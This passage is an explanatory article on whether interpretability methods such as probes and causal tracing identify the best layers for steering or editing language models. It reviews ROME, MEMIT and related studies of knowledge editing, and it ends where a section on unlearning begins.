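# Whether probes and causal tracing show where to intervene on a language model

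## What it means to locate a concept and to intervene on it

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers who study language models, the programs that continue a text one word or word-piece at a time, often want to change one behaviour, such as a wrong fact or a habit of repeating popular misconceptions, and leave the rest of the model alone. Even a small model has thousands of places where they could make such a change. They usually search for the place where the concept shows up and then intervene there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes that search as a standard first step for many kinds of intervention.

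Researchers have to test whether the place where a concept shows up in a model is also the best place to change it. Most of the evidence comes from open models of roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters, because outsiders can inspect and alter their internals. Nobody has shown that the results carry over to much larger commercial systems.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes a weight for the current token and every earlier one, then brings in a weighted mix of information from those tokens. An MLP block, a small network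 of two matrices with a nonlinear step between them, transforms each token's vector separately.

Neither component replaces the vector. The layer adds their outputs to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is a token's vector after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the summed output of that layer's attention heads, and $m_\ell$ is the output of its MLP block. The vector that the layers update is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

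The additive design makes the methods below possible. A researcher can examine one component's contribution separately, or add a vector to the stream, and the later layers will process it along with everything else. The design also means that information written at layer 5 may still be in the stream at layer 20, whether or not any component in between uses it.

A site here is any place in the model where one can read or intervene: a layer's residual stream, an attention head or an MLP block. Localization means naming the sites held responsible for a behaviour or a piece of knowledge. There are many sites to choose from. Alpaca-7B, the open model used in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025), has 1,024 attention heads alone, with 32 in each of its 32 layers.

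### Reading a concept with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations (the vectors at a site) while the model itself stays fixed. They collect texts that carry a label, say true and false answers to questions, run each text through the model and record the activation $x$ at the site. Then they fit the classifier on part of the data and test it on the rest. The share of held-out examples it gets right is the probe accuracy. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used a linear probe of the plainest kind:

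$$p(\text{true} \mid x) = \text{sigmoid}(\langle \theta, x \rangle) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\langle \theta, x \rangle}}$$

Training finds the vector $\theta$. The product $\langle \theta, x \rangle$ measures how far the activation $x$ lies along $\theta$, and the sigmoid converts it to a probability. Training one probe at each site and comparing their accuracies shows where in the model the label is easy to read.

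Most researchers prefer linear probes because a more elaborate classifier may work out or memorise an answer that the activation does not hold in any useful form. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, which is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. The difference tends to be large for linear probes but often not for nonlinear ones, so part of the nonlinear probes' accuracy may come from memorising.

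High probe accuracy shows that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Probing researchers had pointed this out well before anyone compared probe accuracies with steering effects. Belinkov explained that researchers train the probe separately, on finished activations, so its score does not depend on what the model then does with them. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) that probes could recover a property well above chance even when it was random noise unrelated to the model's task. A probe can also detect a different feature from the one it was trained to find. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a synthetic test in which the representation did not contain the concept. Probe accuracy stayed near 50% when concept and task were uncorrelated, but rose with the correlation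 because the probe was picking up the task feature instead. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tried a more direct check called amnesic probing. They removed the directions their probes relied on from the activations, then measured how much worse the model predicted text. By Belinkov's account, removing properties with high probe accuracy did not always make the predictions much worse. However, Giulianelli and colleagues had improved a model's subject-verb agreement in 2018 by nudging activations along a probe's gradient, which suggests that their probe had found information the model used. Barez and colleagues also caution that unchanged behaviour after a removal does not prove that the model was not using the information, since a second copy elsewhere may do the same job.

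### Causal tracing

Causal tracing avoids part of this difficulty because it measures the model's own output. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where a model retrieves facts. The method requires three kinds of run, shown here for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

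1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher stores every activation and notes the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The model no longer has a clear subject to work with, and the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the researcher overwrites the activation with its clean copy from the first run. The later layers then compute as usual.

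Repeating the restoration run for every token and layer gives a grid of probabilities. If restoring one clean activation at a site brings the answer back while the input is still damaged, the activation at that site helps cause the model's answer for that fact.

Meng and colleagues report the plain difference between the restored and the corrupted probability. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, divide that difference by the total amount lost, which puts all facts on one scale:

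$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For the Space Needle prompt, the reported clean probability is 0.923 and the corrupted probability is 0.001. Suppose, for illustration, that restoring one activation raises the probability to 0.50. The tracing effect is then (0.50 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.499 / 0.922, or about 0.54. A value of 0 would mean that the restoration had no effect, and 1 would mean that it fully recovered the clean probability.

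The division matters because facts differ greatly in how much probability the noise can remove. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Meng and colleagues found that the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the most effective single activation, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered an average of 8.7 points, or 47% of the loss (dividing one average by the other).

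Researchers usually measure "the effect of a layer" by restoring several neighbouring layers at once, ten in the Space Needle example and five in the main experiments of Hase and colleagues. With a window of five, the score for layer 12 describes layers 10 to 14. To get one number per layer, they also take the highest value over all tokens in the prompt. A tracing score therefore locates a fact to a group of neighbouring layers, whereas an edit may change a single matrix.

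### Weight edits and steering

Interventions on a model are of two kinds. A weight edit changes the stored parameters, and the change lasts until someone undoes it. Most knowledge editing, which makes a model output a different fact, uses weight edits. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in the same paper as causal tracing.

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP block, $W$, as a lookup table. An incoming vector $k$, the key, stands for the subject, and the product $Wk$, the value, carries what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor computes a key $k_*$ by averaging the block's inner activation over several short texts that end in "Space Needle". An optimisation then finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that token. The last step rewrites the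 matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

The vector $\Lambda$ is scaled so that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ holds exactly. $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text (a sample of Wikipedia) and keeps the disturbance to other stored facts small. The calculation doesn't select the layer, so the user has to choose one beforehand, and localization informs that choice. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the default is layer 6, based on causal tracing results averaged over many facts.

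Steering leaves the weights as they are and adds a vector $v$ to the activations while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. One candidate for $v$ is the probe's own vector $\theta$. A more common one is the difference-of-means direction, which needs no classifier:

$$v = \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{concept present}) - \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{concept absent})$$

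The direction that best separates two classes can differ from the one that best steers the model, even within a single site. Li and colleagues compared steering LLaMA-7B along a probe's direction with steering along the difference between the class means, tuning the strength separately for each. On a combined score for truthful and informative answers, the model reached 30.5% without steering, 34.8% with the probe's direction, and 42.3% with the difference of means.

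Steering and weight editing overlap. When the steering vector is constant, as it is for Li and colleagues, one can write it permanently into the model's bias terms (fixed numbers that a layer adds to its output), which makes the steering a weight edit.

Any large enough vector will change a model's behavior somehow, so a steering result needs a control that adds a random vector of the same size at the same site. In the comparison just described, random directions scored 31.2%, barely above the unmodified model, so the direction mattered. This control doesn't test whether the site mattered, because the site is the same in both cases.

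The choice of site needs its own control, in which researchers apply the same intervention at randomly chosen sites. Without this control, a successful intervention at a localized site is hard to interpret, because researchers can't tell how many other sites would have worked as well. Wang and Veitch randomly drew 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B, computed steering vectors for them in the usual way and scored the model's answers across a range of steering strengths. They did this 16 times to get a spread of results for comparison with the localized heads.

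### The assumption under test

Wang and Veitch describe the reasoning behind many interpretability studies as a four-step template. Researchers use a heuristic such as a probe or causal tracing to find a candidate site. They record the activations there, change them, and look at the new output. If the output changes as expected, they count this as evidence that the site is responsible for the behaviour. People who build editing and steering methods reason in the other direction, inferring that if a site is responsible for a behaviour, they should intervene there to change it.

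Hase and colleagues call this a reasonable assumption, and it is. A mechanic who wants to fix the brakes does not start with the radio. But their own test of it on GPT-J, which found almost no link between tracing effects and the success of an edit, raised the question of what a successful edit at a localized site had ever shown. They name three claims that it leaves untested:

- **Proportion.** Interventions succeed in proportion to the localization score. Testing this takes many sites or many facts with different scores, to see whether success rises with them.
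- **Necessity.** One has to intervene at this site to get the change. A single equally good result elsewhere refutes it.
- **Best choice.** No other site works better. Only a comparison with the other available sites can settle this, usually a layer sweep, in which researchers apply the same intervention at each layer in turn and record its effect.

These claims can be true or false independently. A site may give the best results without being necessary, because a dozen others come close. Scores may rise with success over most of the model even if the highest-scoring site is not the best place to intervene. Necessity matters for theories about where a model stores its knowledge, while an engineer choosing a layer only needs to know which one works best. Many papers in this area report a correlation, which is evidence about whether scores and success rise together, but readers can easily mistake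 it for advice on where to intervene.

### How to score a prediction

An invented example shows how much locating a concept can differ from intervening on it. Researchers train a probe at each layer of a five-layer model, then apply a steering vector at each layer in turn and record how much the target behaviour increases.

| Layer | Probe accuracy | Rank | Steering effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
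| 1 | .70 | 1 | .00 | 1 |
| 2 | .85 | 2 | .10 | 3 |
| 3 | .92 | 3 | .40 | 5 |
| 4 | .94 | 4 | .30 | 4 |
| 5 | .95 | 5 | .05 | 2 |

(Rank 1 is the lowest value in each column.)

Rank correlation measures how well the two orderings agree. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. With $d$ for the difference between a layer's two ranks and $n$ for the number of layers, the formula is

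$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The rank differences are 0, −1, −2, 0 and 3, and their squares add up to 14, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 84/120 = +0.30. The linear correlation on the raw values is higher, at about 0.58. A reader who saw either number in a paper's abstract would likely conclude that probe accuracy is a rough but usable guide to where to intervene.

The probe is most accurate at layer 5, but steering there has an effect of .05. The sweep peaks at layer 3, with an effect of .40. The peak gap, the distance between the layer where the predictor is highest and the layer where steering works best, is two layers. The share of the best effect recovered is .05/.40, or 12.5%. Choosing a layer at random would do better on average, since the mean effect over the five layers is .17, or 42.5% of the best. Probe accuracy therefore led to a bad choice of layer, even though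 it correlates positively with the steering effect.

This is because a correlation depends on every layer, while the choice of where to steer depends only on the top-ranked one. Here the agreement comes largely from layer 1, where the probe is poor, steering does nothing, and no one would have chosen to steer. A predictor can also pick the best layer without correlating with the steering effects at all. If it ranks layer 3 first and the other four in exactly reverse order, its rank correlation with those effects is 0.

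The peak gap can also mislead when reported alone. A predictor may miss the peak by ten layers and lose almost nothing if the effect is nearly flat across the middle of the model, but missing a sharp peak by one layer can lose most of the effect. For choosing a site, the share of the best effect recovered is the most useful of these numbers, provided the average over random sites is reported alongside it.

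## Whether causal tracing picks the best layer to edit

Knowledge editing is a good test of whether localization shows where to intervene. ROME and its successor, MEMIT, both edit layers chosen using causal tracing, and both change facts reliably. Hase and colleagues asked whether the tracing contributed to that success.

### How ROME and MEMIT got their layers

Causal tracing produces a separate grid of effects for each fact, so Meng and colleagues averaged the grids over many facts to find a layer for ROME to edit. In GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject raised the answer's probability by an average of up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention outputs there raised it by only 1.6. They then repeated the restoration runs with the MLP blocks at that token frozen at their corrupted outputs, so that the restored activation could not influence them. Restorations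 in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention heads made no comparable difference. They inferred that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall the fact and that attention later copies it to the end of the prompt.

ROME rewrites one such block by pairing the subject's key $k_*$ with a new value $v_*$. The value is the vector $z$ that minimises

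$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(\text{Paris} \mid x_j + p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ as the block's output at the subject's last token, $p$ is the prompt and $x_j$ is one of about 50 short random openings placed in front of it. The first term rewards "Paris". The second compares predictions for the neutral prompt $p'$, "Space Needle is a", before and after the change, and penalises any difference, so that the Space Needle stays a tower while its city changes. The scaled vector in ROME's update is then

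$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying the updated matrix by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$. None of these steps uses a tracing result, so researchers could later run them at other layers to test the choice of layer.

MEMIT extends the method to thousands of facts at once. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) ran causal tracing on 501 facts in GPT-J and looked for the layers where freezing the MLP blocks most reduced the causal effect. This reduction shrinks after layer 8, so they edited layers 3 to 8. For GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, they edited layers 6 to 10.

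The editor first finds a vector $z$ that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream at the top layer of the range, $L$. The difference between $z$ and the current vector $h^L$ is the change that all the layers must supply together. Working upwards, each layer $\ell$ receives

$$r^{\ell} = \frac{z - h^{L}}{L - \ell + 1}$$

With $L = 8$, layer 3 gets a sixth of the difference. The editor recomputes the activations, gives layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and continues until layer 8 takes the rest, so every layer contributes about the same amount. Within a layer, one calculation inserts all the new facts:

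$$\Delta = E K^{\top}(C_0 + K K^{\top})^{-1}$$

$K$ holds the new keys, $E$ holds the differences between the wanted values and the old matrix's outputs, and $C_0$ represents the keys already in use. This least-squares solution balances the new facts against the old ones, whereas ROME fits its one new value exactly. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with this method, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one for 98.9% of the facts. After 10,000 sequential ROME edits, the figure was 50.2%.

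(Layer numbers differ between papers. Hase and colleagues call ROME's default in GPT-J layer 6 and give the edited range as 4 to 9, where the MEMIT paper has 5 and 3 to 8. One team probably counts from 1 and the other from 0.)

### Tracing effect and edit success, fact by fact

Facts differ more than an average over hundreds of them shows. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J one at a time, the effect for many of them peaked outside layers 4 to 9, at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Part of this variation comes from the measurement. A ten-layer window centred on layer 5 restores layers 1 to 10, but one centred on layer 1 can only restore layers 1 to 5. Early peaks therefore appear closer to layer 5 with wide windows and closer to the first layer with narrow ones. Even so, if tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit at layer 6 should work less well for a fact whose effect peaks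 at layer 18 than for one whose effect peaks near layer 6.

To check, they took a tenth of CounterFact, a dataset from the ROME paper that pairs each true statement with a false answer to insert. They kept the facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, about a third. One example is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", with "Spain" as the true answer and "Sweden" as the false one. They edited each of the 652 facts with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28) and measured success with a rewrite score:

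$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}$$

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved. If "Sweden" had a probability of 0.02 before the edit and 0.90 after it, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with more of their tracing effect at that layer were slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

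Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to the edits at all layers together and measured R², the share of the variation in rewrite scores that each regression accounts for. A regression using only the edit layer, which predicts each layer's average score, had an R² of 0.947. One using only the tracing effect had an R² of 0.016. Using both gave 0.948, so once the layer is known, the tracing effect accounts for about another tenth of a percentage point of the variation. Predictions from the layer were off by 0.02 on average, and predictions from the tracing effect by 0.21.

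The extra 0.001 is statistically significant (p < 0.0001) because several thousand edits are enough to detect a very small relationship. That relationship isn't necessarily helpful, since the combined regression fits a separate slope for each layer, and a negative slope raises R² just as a positive one does.

### The ceiling on rewrite scores

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. Edits at the other layers nearly always succeeded, which left few failures for any measurement to predict and considerably weakens the headline numbers. The layer-only regression had an R² of 0.947 and a root-mean-square error of 0.073, which together imply a standard deviation of about 0.32 in rewrite scores over all the edits. Eight layers averaging 0.98 and a ninth averaging 0 would by themselves produce a standard deviation of 0.31. The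 high R² therefore mostly reflects ROME's failure at layer 28, a layer nobody would have chosen to edit.

Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with outcomes that leave more room for tracing to matter, so the evidence does not rest only on a test that ROME may be too good for. One of these outcomes, the paraphrase score, applies the same formula to rewordings of the prompt. For ROME, the edit layer alone explained 27.9% of the variance in this score, and tracing alone explained 0.1%. Together they explained 30.3%, so tracing added at most 2.4 points. Much of the remaining variance may be noise, since CounterFact's paraphrases put unrelated sentences in front of the prompt. An overall score, which averages the rewrite score, the paraphrase score and a score for leaving similar subjects unchanged, had a somewhat negative relationship with tracing at most layers.

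A null result could also arise if every layer held a little of every fact, because an edit to any layer would then change part of it. Hase and colleagues therefore separately analyzed the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For those facts, predicting edit success from the layer alone gave an R² of 0.927, and adding the tracing effect raised it only to 0.929. The results were much the same with a second dataset made up of questions (zsRE), with GPT-2 XL, with a ten-layer tracing window, and with tracing effects taken only at the last subject token. A different localization method, which sets activations to zero and measures how much of the answer's probability disappears, predicted edit success no better.

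These results all come from short English prompts about simple relations, in two models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues say the results might differ for larger models and other kinds of knowledge.

### Making the edit resemble the trace

Causal tracing results may not match editing results because the two operations differ. Tracing uses a noised subject and measures the probability of the correct answer, while ROME uses a clean subject and raises the probability of a wrong answer. Hase and colleagues designed four more editing problems that differ from tracing in fewer ways, and ran each with four editing methods.

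The editing methods were ROME, MEMIT over five layers, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. Constrained fine-tuning is ordinary training on the desired answer, with a limit on how far each weight may move. Causal tracing also restored five layers at a time, so the five-layer methods could edit exactly the layers that tracing had restored.

| Editing problem | Aim, for the Madrid prompt | R² from edit layer alone | Gain from adding tracing |
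|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" likely | .677 to .947 | .001 to .002 |
| Tracing reversal | Make likely whatever the model outputs when noise hides the subject | .067 to .751 | 0 to .015 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | .643 to .925 | 0 to .003 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" even more likely | .383 to .905 | 0 to .011 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely although noise hides the subject | .345 to .697 | .003 to .032 |

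(Ranges cover the four editing methods; the outcome is the rewrite score.)

Tracing added at most 0.3 points of explained variance for fact erasure. This is the most surprising row in the table, because knowing where a fact is stored ought to help someone remove it.

Fact forcing is the closest match to tracing, and it gave the only two gains near 3 points, both with fine-tuning. For fact forcing, the tracing effect alone had an R² of about 0.10, and plots for individual layers show an upward trend. In the other rows, neither changing the target answer nor switching from raising a probability to lowering it made much difference, which leaves the noised subject as the explanation. In practice, no one needs to correct a model's answer about a subject that noise has scrambled, so the one case where tracing helps has little practical use. Even in that case, Hase and colleagues found it better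 to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

That last piece of advice deserves some caution because they tuned every method's settings on 100 facts while editing layer 6, which may make layer 6 and its neighbours look better than they should in comparisons between layers. The tuning matters less for the main result, which compares facts edited at the same layer.

### Why an edit can succeed where tracing finds little

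Information about a fact builds up gradually in the residual stream. Hase and colleagues suggest that a single strong edit, made before or after the layers that normally supply the fact, may outweigh what five or ten of those layers contribute. They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, tracing correctly finds the layers that supply the fact but doesn't show which others could.

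They offer this as a hypothesis and point to a difficulty with it. Arbitrarily rearranging a transformer's layers does serious damage, so later layers must depend on getting the right inputs from earlier ones. But if an edit works equally well at almost any depth, it should hardly matter where information enters the stream.

Meng and colleagues had already proposed half of this idea in the ROME paper, where they conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of the middle MLP layers. If they are right, a fact's own tracing profile should be little help in choosing which middle layer to edit, and one would expect the near-zero correlations found there. The conjecture doesn't explain ROME's high rewrite scores at layers 1 and 25.

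Hase and colleagues conclude that finding which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt (tracing) is a different problem from finding which weights one can change to alter the answer (editing). A successful edit at a traced layer therefore doesn't confirm the trace. They don't think this difference makes the tracing results wrong.

### A null for single facts and a null for averages

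Tracing effects can correlate with edit success across layers without correlating across facts. Suppose layer 6 has both the highest average tracing effect and the highest average edit success, but facts with unusually strong tracing effects at layer 6 are no easier to edit there than other facts. Average tracing effects would then identify the best layer to edit, even though the correlation across facts at that layer is zero. A regression that includes the edit layer already accounts for each layer's average edit success, so the gains in the table above measure only how much tracing helps predict which individual facts are easier to edit at a given layer.

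ROME and MEMIT used average causal tracing results to choose one layer, or one range of layers, for all edits, rather than choosing separately for each fact. Anyone doing the same only needs the average to point to a good layer or range. The null result of Hase and colleagues doesn't settle whether it does.

Some evidence suggests that causal tracing roughly picks the best layer to edit. The ROME paper tests edits across layers and tokens in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Edits generalised best to rewordings at layer 18, three layers from the tracing peak at layer 15. The MEMIT paper compares edits to five sets of layers in GPT-J, four from the region of high tracing effect and one from late layers with low effects. Edits to the late layers did considerably worse. This comparison favours the traced region over one alternative, but it doesn't show that the region is the best place to edit.

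Tracing looks more useful for choosing the token. It pointed to the last token of the subject, which is not an obvious choice, and the ROME sweep confirmed that edits at earlier or later tokens generalised poorly or spilled over to other subjects. Hase and colleagues accept this, although they note that only a regression over individual facts would rule out confounding with the choice of layer. Tracing deserves only part of the credit for identifying the type of module to edit. Attention layers can also show large tracing effects, and in GPT-J the earliest ones do so at the last subject token. The freezing test gave evidence against editing attention layers, and trial edits to them then worked much worse than edits to MLP blocks.

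The best layer also depends on the editing method and the measure of success. For plain fine-tuning on single facts in GPT-J, the ROME team found that layer 21 worked best, far above the layers that causal tracing identifies. Hase and colleagues measured how much an edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject, for example by making the model describe an island as a university campus. Edits to later layers usually disturbed the description less than edits to earlier ones. Averaged causal tracing identifies the same layers whatever the editing method or measure of success, so it can't be right for all of them.

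### Later comparisons

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) is the most direct follow-up on averages. Datta and colleagues edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, using R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME. They compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. The table shows rewrite accuracies for both and for the layer that causal tracing selected, in the cases where they report all three.

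| Model and dataset | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer | Layer chosen by tracing | Share of best fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 1.000 | .987 | .942 | 95% |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | .890 | .826 | .689 | 84% |
| Gemma3-12B, WikiBio | .930 | .854 | .682 | 80% |

(The last column is a division of the two before it.)

The difference between the two left-hand columns is the most that accuracy could improve by choosing a layer separately for each fact. On CounterFact, where Hase and colleagues did most of their work, knowing the best layer for every fact would raise accuracy by only 1.3 points over a well-chosen fixed layer. The true gain is probably smaller, because the best of 48 results for each fact is partly luck. On WikiBio, which asks for longer biographical text, the possible gain is 6 to 8 points.

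Choosing the fixed layer by tracing leads to a loss of about 5% on CounterFact and 16 to 20% on WikiBio. There is less evidence on how tracing compares with choosing a layer at random. Datta and colleagues report that layers chosen by tracing beat random layers, but their main comparison with random choice tests their own method on zsRE, and they drew only three random layers per model. In LLaMA2-7B, the random layers reached a rewrite accuracy of .958 against .963 for their method, so the choice of layer hardly mattered in that model. The gap was much wider in Gemma3-12B, at .820 against .954.

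Their method compares gradients, the directions in which training would push the weights. For each layer $L$ it computes

$$\phi_L = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{old answer}_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{new answer}_i)$$

and selects the layer with the highest total. The score takes the new answer into account, which causal tracing never sees. In GPT-2 XL, its overall scores beat those of tracing by an average of 1.9%, with one exception: on WikiBio, tracing chose the better layer for EMMET, another relative of ROME. It doesn't match a full search either. With R-ROME on WikiBio it reached .748, compared with .826 for the best fixed layer.

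Computing time may matter more to a practitioner than any of these differences. A search on a tenth of the data usually found either the best layer for the rest or one almost as good. Datta and colleagues found that tracing, which is meant to make that search unnecessary, in some cases took about as long as trying every layer. The gradient method was 30 to 60 times faster.

They also cite follow-up work that confirms the weak link between tracing and editing in additional models, but that work is Peter Hase's 2024 doctoral thesis, so it isn't an independent replication.

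Tracing and editing profiles can agree closely in one model and diverge in another. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares them in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, rather than writing from left to right as most language models do. The researchers averaged tracing effects over windows of four layers and correlated them with the results of editing the same windows. The correlation was .98 in LLaDA but .33 in Dream, where tracing effects fell off after the early-to-middle layers while edits kept working over a much broader range. Two other localization methods, one based on gradients and one on disabling MLP blocks, agreed with tracing in both models. The localization in Dream was therefore consistent, but editing also worked in layers it didn't mark. This fits the overriding hypothesis well, and it means that the close agreement in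 LLaDA can't be assumed to hold in other models.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller comparison, using an editor for models that process both images and text. The researchers edited Gemma3 at its last three layers, at layers chosen by tracing, and at layers chosen separately for each input. Reliability, the basic measure of success, was 94.8, 95.2 and 96.0 respectively. The traced layers scored higher than the last three on one generalisation measure (75.0 against 70.9), but lower on the matching measure of side effects (17.4 against 19.8). The last three layers are also a weak baseline, so a traced layer that beats them may still be far from the best.

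Tracing may predict so little about individual facts partly because its result changes with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring localization and editing, gives some examples. For the Eiffel Tower's location, the traced layer was 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Two wordings about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These few examples don't show how often such shifts happen. But if shifts of four layers are common, a tracing score for one prompt is a noisy measure of where the fact is, and that noise weakens its correlation with anything else. Averaging over many prompts would reduce the noise, which is another reason to judge averaged tracing separately.

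### The dispute over knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 that individual facts depend on small groups of MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. They found the neurons with a gradient-based score, then amplified or suppressed them to see whether the model expressed the fact more or less strongly. They also edited facts by changing the weights attached to those neurons.

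The method transferred badly to GPT-2 XL. When Meng and colleagues applied it, the model preferred the new answer for 28.7% of CounterFact facts, compared with 22.2% before any edit and 100% after ROME. Editing the wrong neurons could explain this result, but so could making too weak a change to the right ones. An edit can also succeed at a site that tracing would never have chosen.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) extends the criticism to ROME. The ROME paper describes a pattern in which MLP blocks in the middle layers recall a fact and attention copies it later. The 2024 paper reports that this pattern is missing from many factual traces and from averages over many facts. If the pattern is absent, the original reason for editing a middle MLP block no longer holds.

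The same work questions what ROME changes. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, ROME succeeded more often than editing knowledge neurons on the edited statement. It did much worse when the researchers tested whether the new fact also held in reverse or with a synonym. In another test, they used ROME to make the model follow "the authors" with "is" instead of "are". The edit worked, but it had no effect on "the pilots". The researchers compare such edits to "brittle patterns of token expression" and doubt that they amount to factual knowledge. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that ROME edits work in one direction only.

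The rewrite score depends only on the next token after a fixed prompt. If ROME mostly installs a link between a subject and a token, it is less surprising that rewrite scores in GPT-J are flat, with edits succeeding at nearly every layer. In that case, a layer's rewrite score is also weak evidence of whether the fact was stored there. Testing reversal and synonymy at each layer might distinguish the layers better than rewrite scores do.

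### How editors choose layers now

Many editing methods still rely on causal tracing, or on layer numbers taken from earlier work that used it. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) describes a MEMIT baseline that keeps layers 3 to 8 for GPT-J and takes layers 5 to 10 for LLaMA from earlier results. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes running causal tracing even on a two-layer toy model before deciding to edit the first layer.

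Researchers were still using causal tracing to choose which layers to edit in 2026. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules expressed as formulas, verbal descriptions and worked examples. Formulas and descriptions peaked in earlier layers and worked examples in middle ones, and the paper used these profiles to decide which groups of layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) selected the six neighbouring layers with the largest total tracing effect, separately for each of six models. Its traces also show that reusing one model's layer numbers for another is risky, because the peak for Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

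Other papers now check their choice of layers by editing. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) traced Gemma-2-2B, chose layers 3 to 10, and also ran MEMIT on the same 1,000 CounterFact facts at eight candidate ranges. A study of masked diffusion models measured editing performance across tokens and layer windows, because tracing alone had not identified the best layers in Dream, one of those models.

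## Whether localization helps to remove knowledge

Where an edit is made may matter more for removing a fact than for replacing one. In GPT-J, ROME can replace an answer by editing almost any layer, whether or not the old answer is still in the weights. That isn't enough for someone who wants to remove a home address from a model, because a differently worded question or a little more training may bring back an address that is still in the weights. The erasure tests of Hase and colleagues didn't cover this, since they measured only the probability of the old answer immediately after the edit.

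Unlearning means removing knowledge from a trained model. Researchers define a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. Ideally, the result would match a model trained without the forget set, but retraining a large model for every deletion takes too much compute. Localized unlearning changes only the parts of the model that seem to hold the forget set, in the hope of preserving the rest of its knowledge.

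Studies of localized unlearning define success differently. The most lenient standard is that the model stops giving the answer to the original prompt. A stricter one also covers paraphrases and other formats, such as multiple choice. The strictest is that the answer doesn't return when researchers briefly retrain the model on related data, a test they call relearning.

### Switching off neurons

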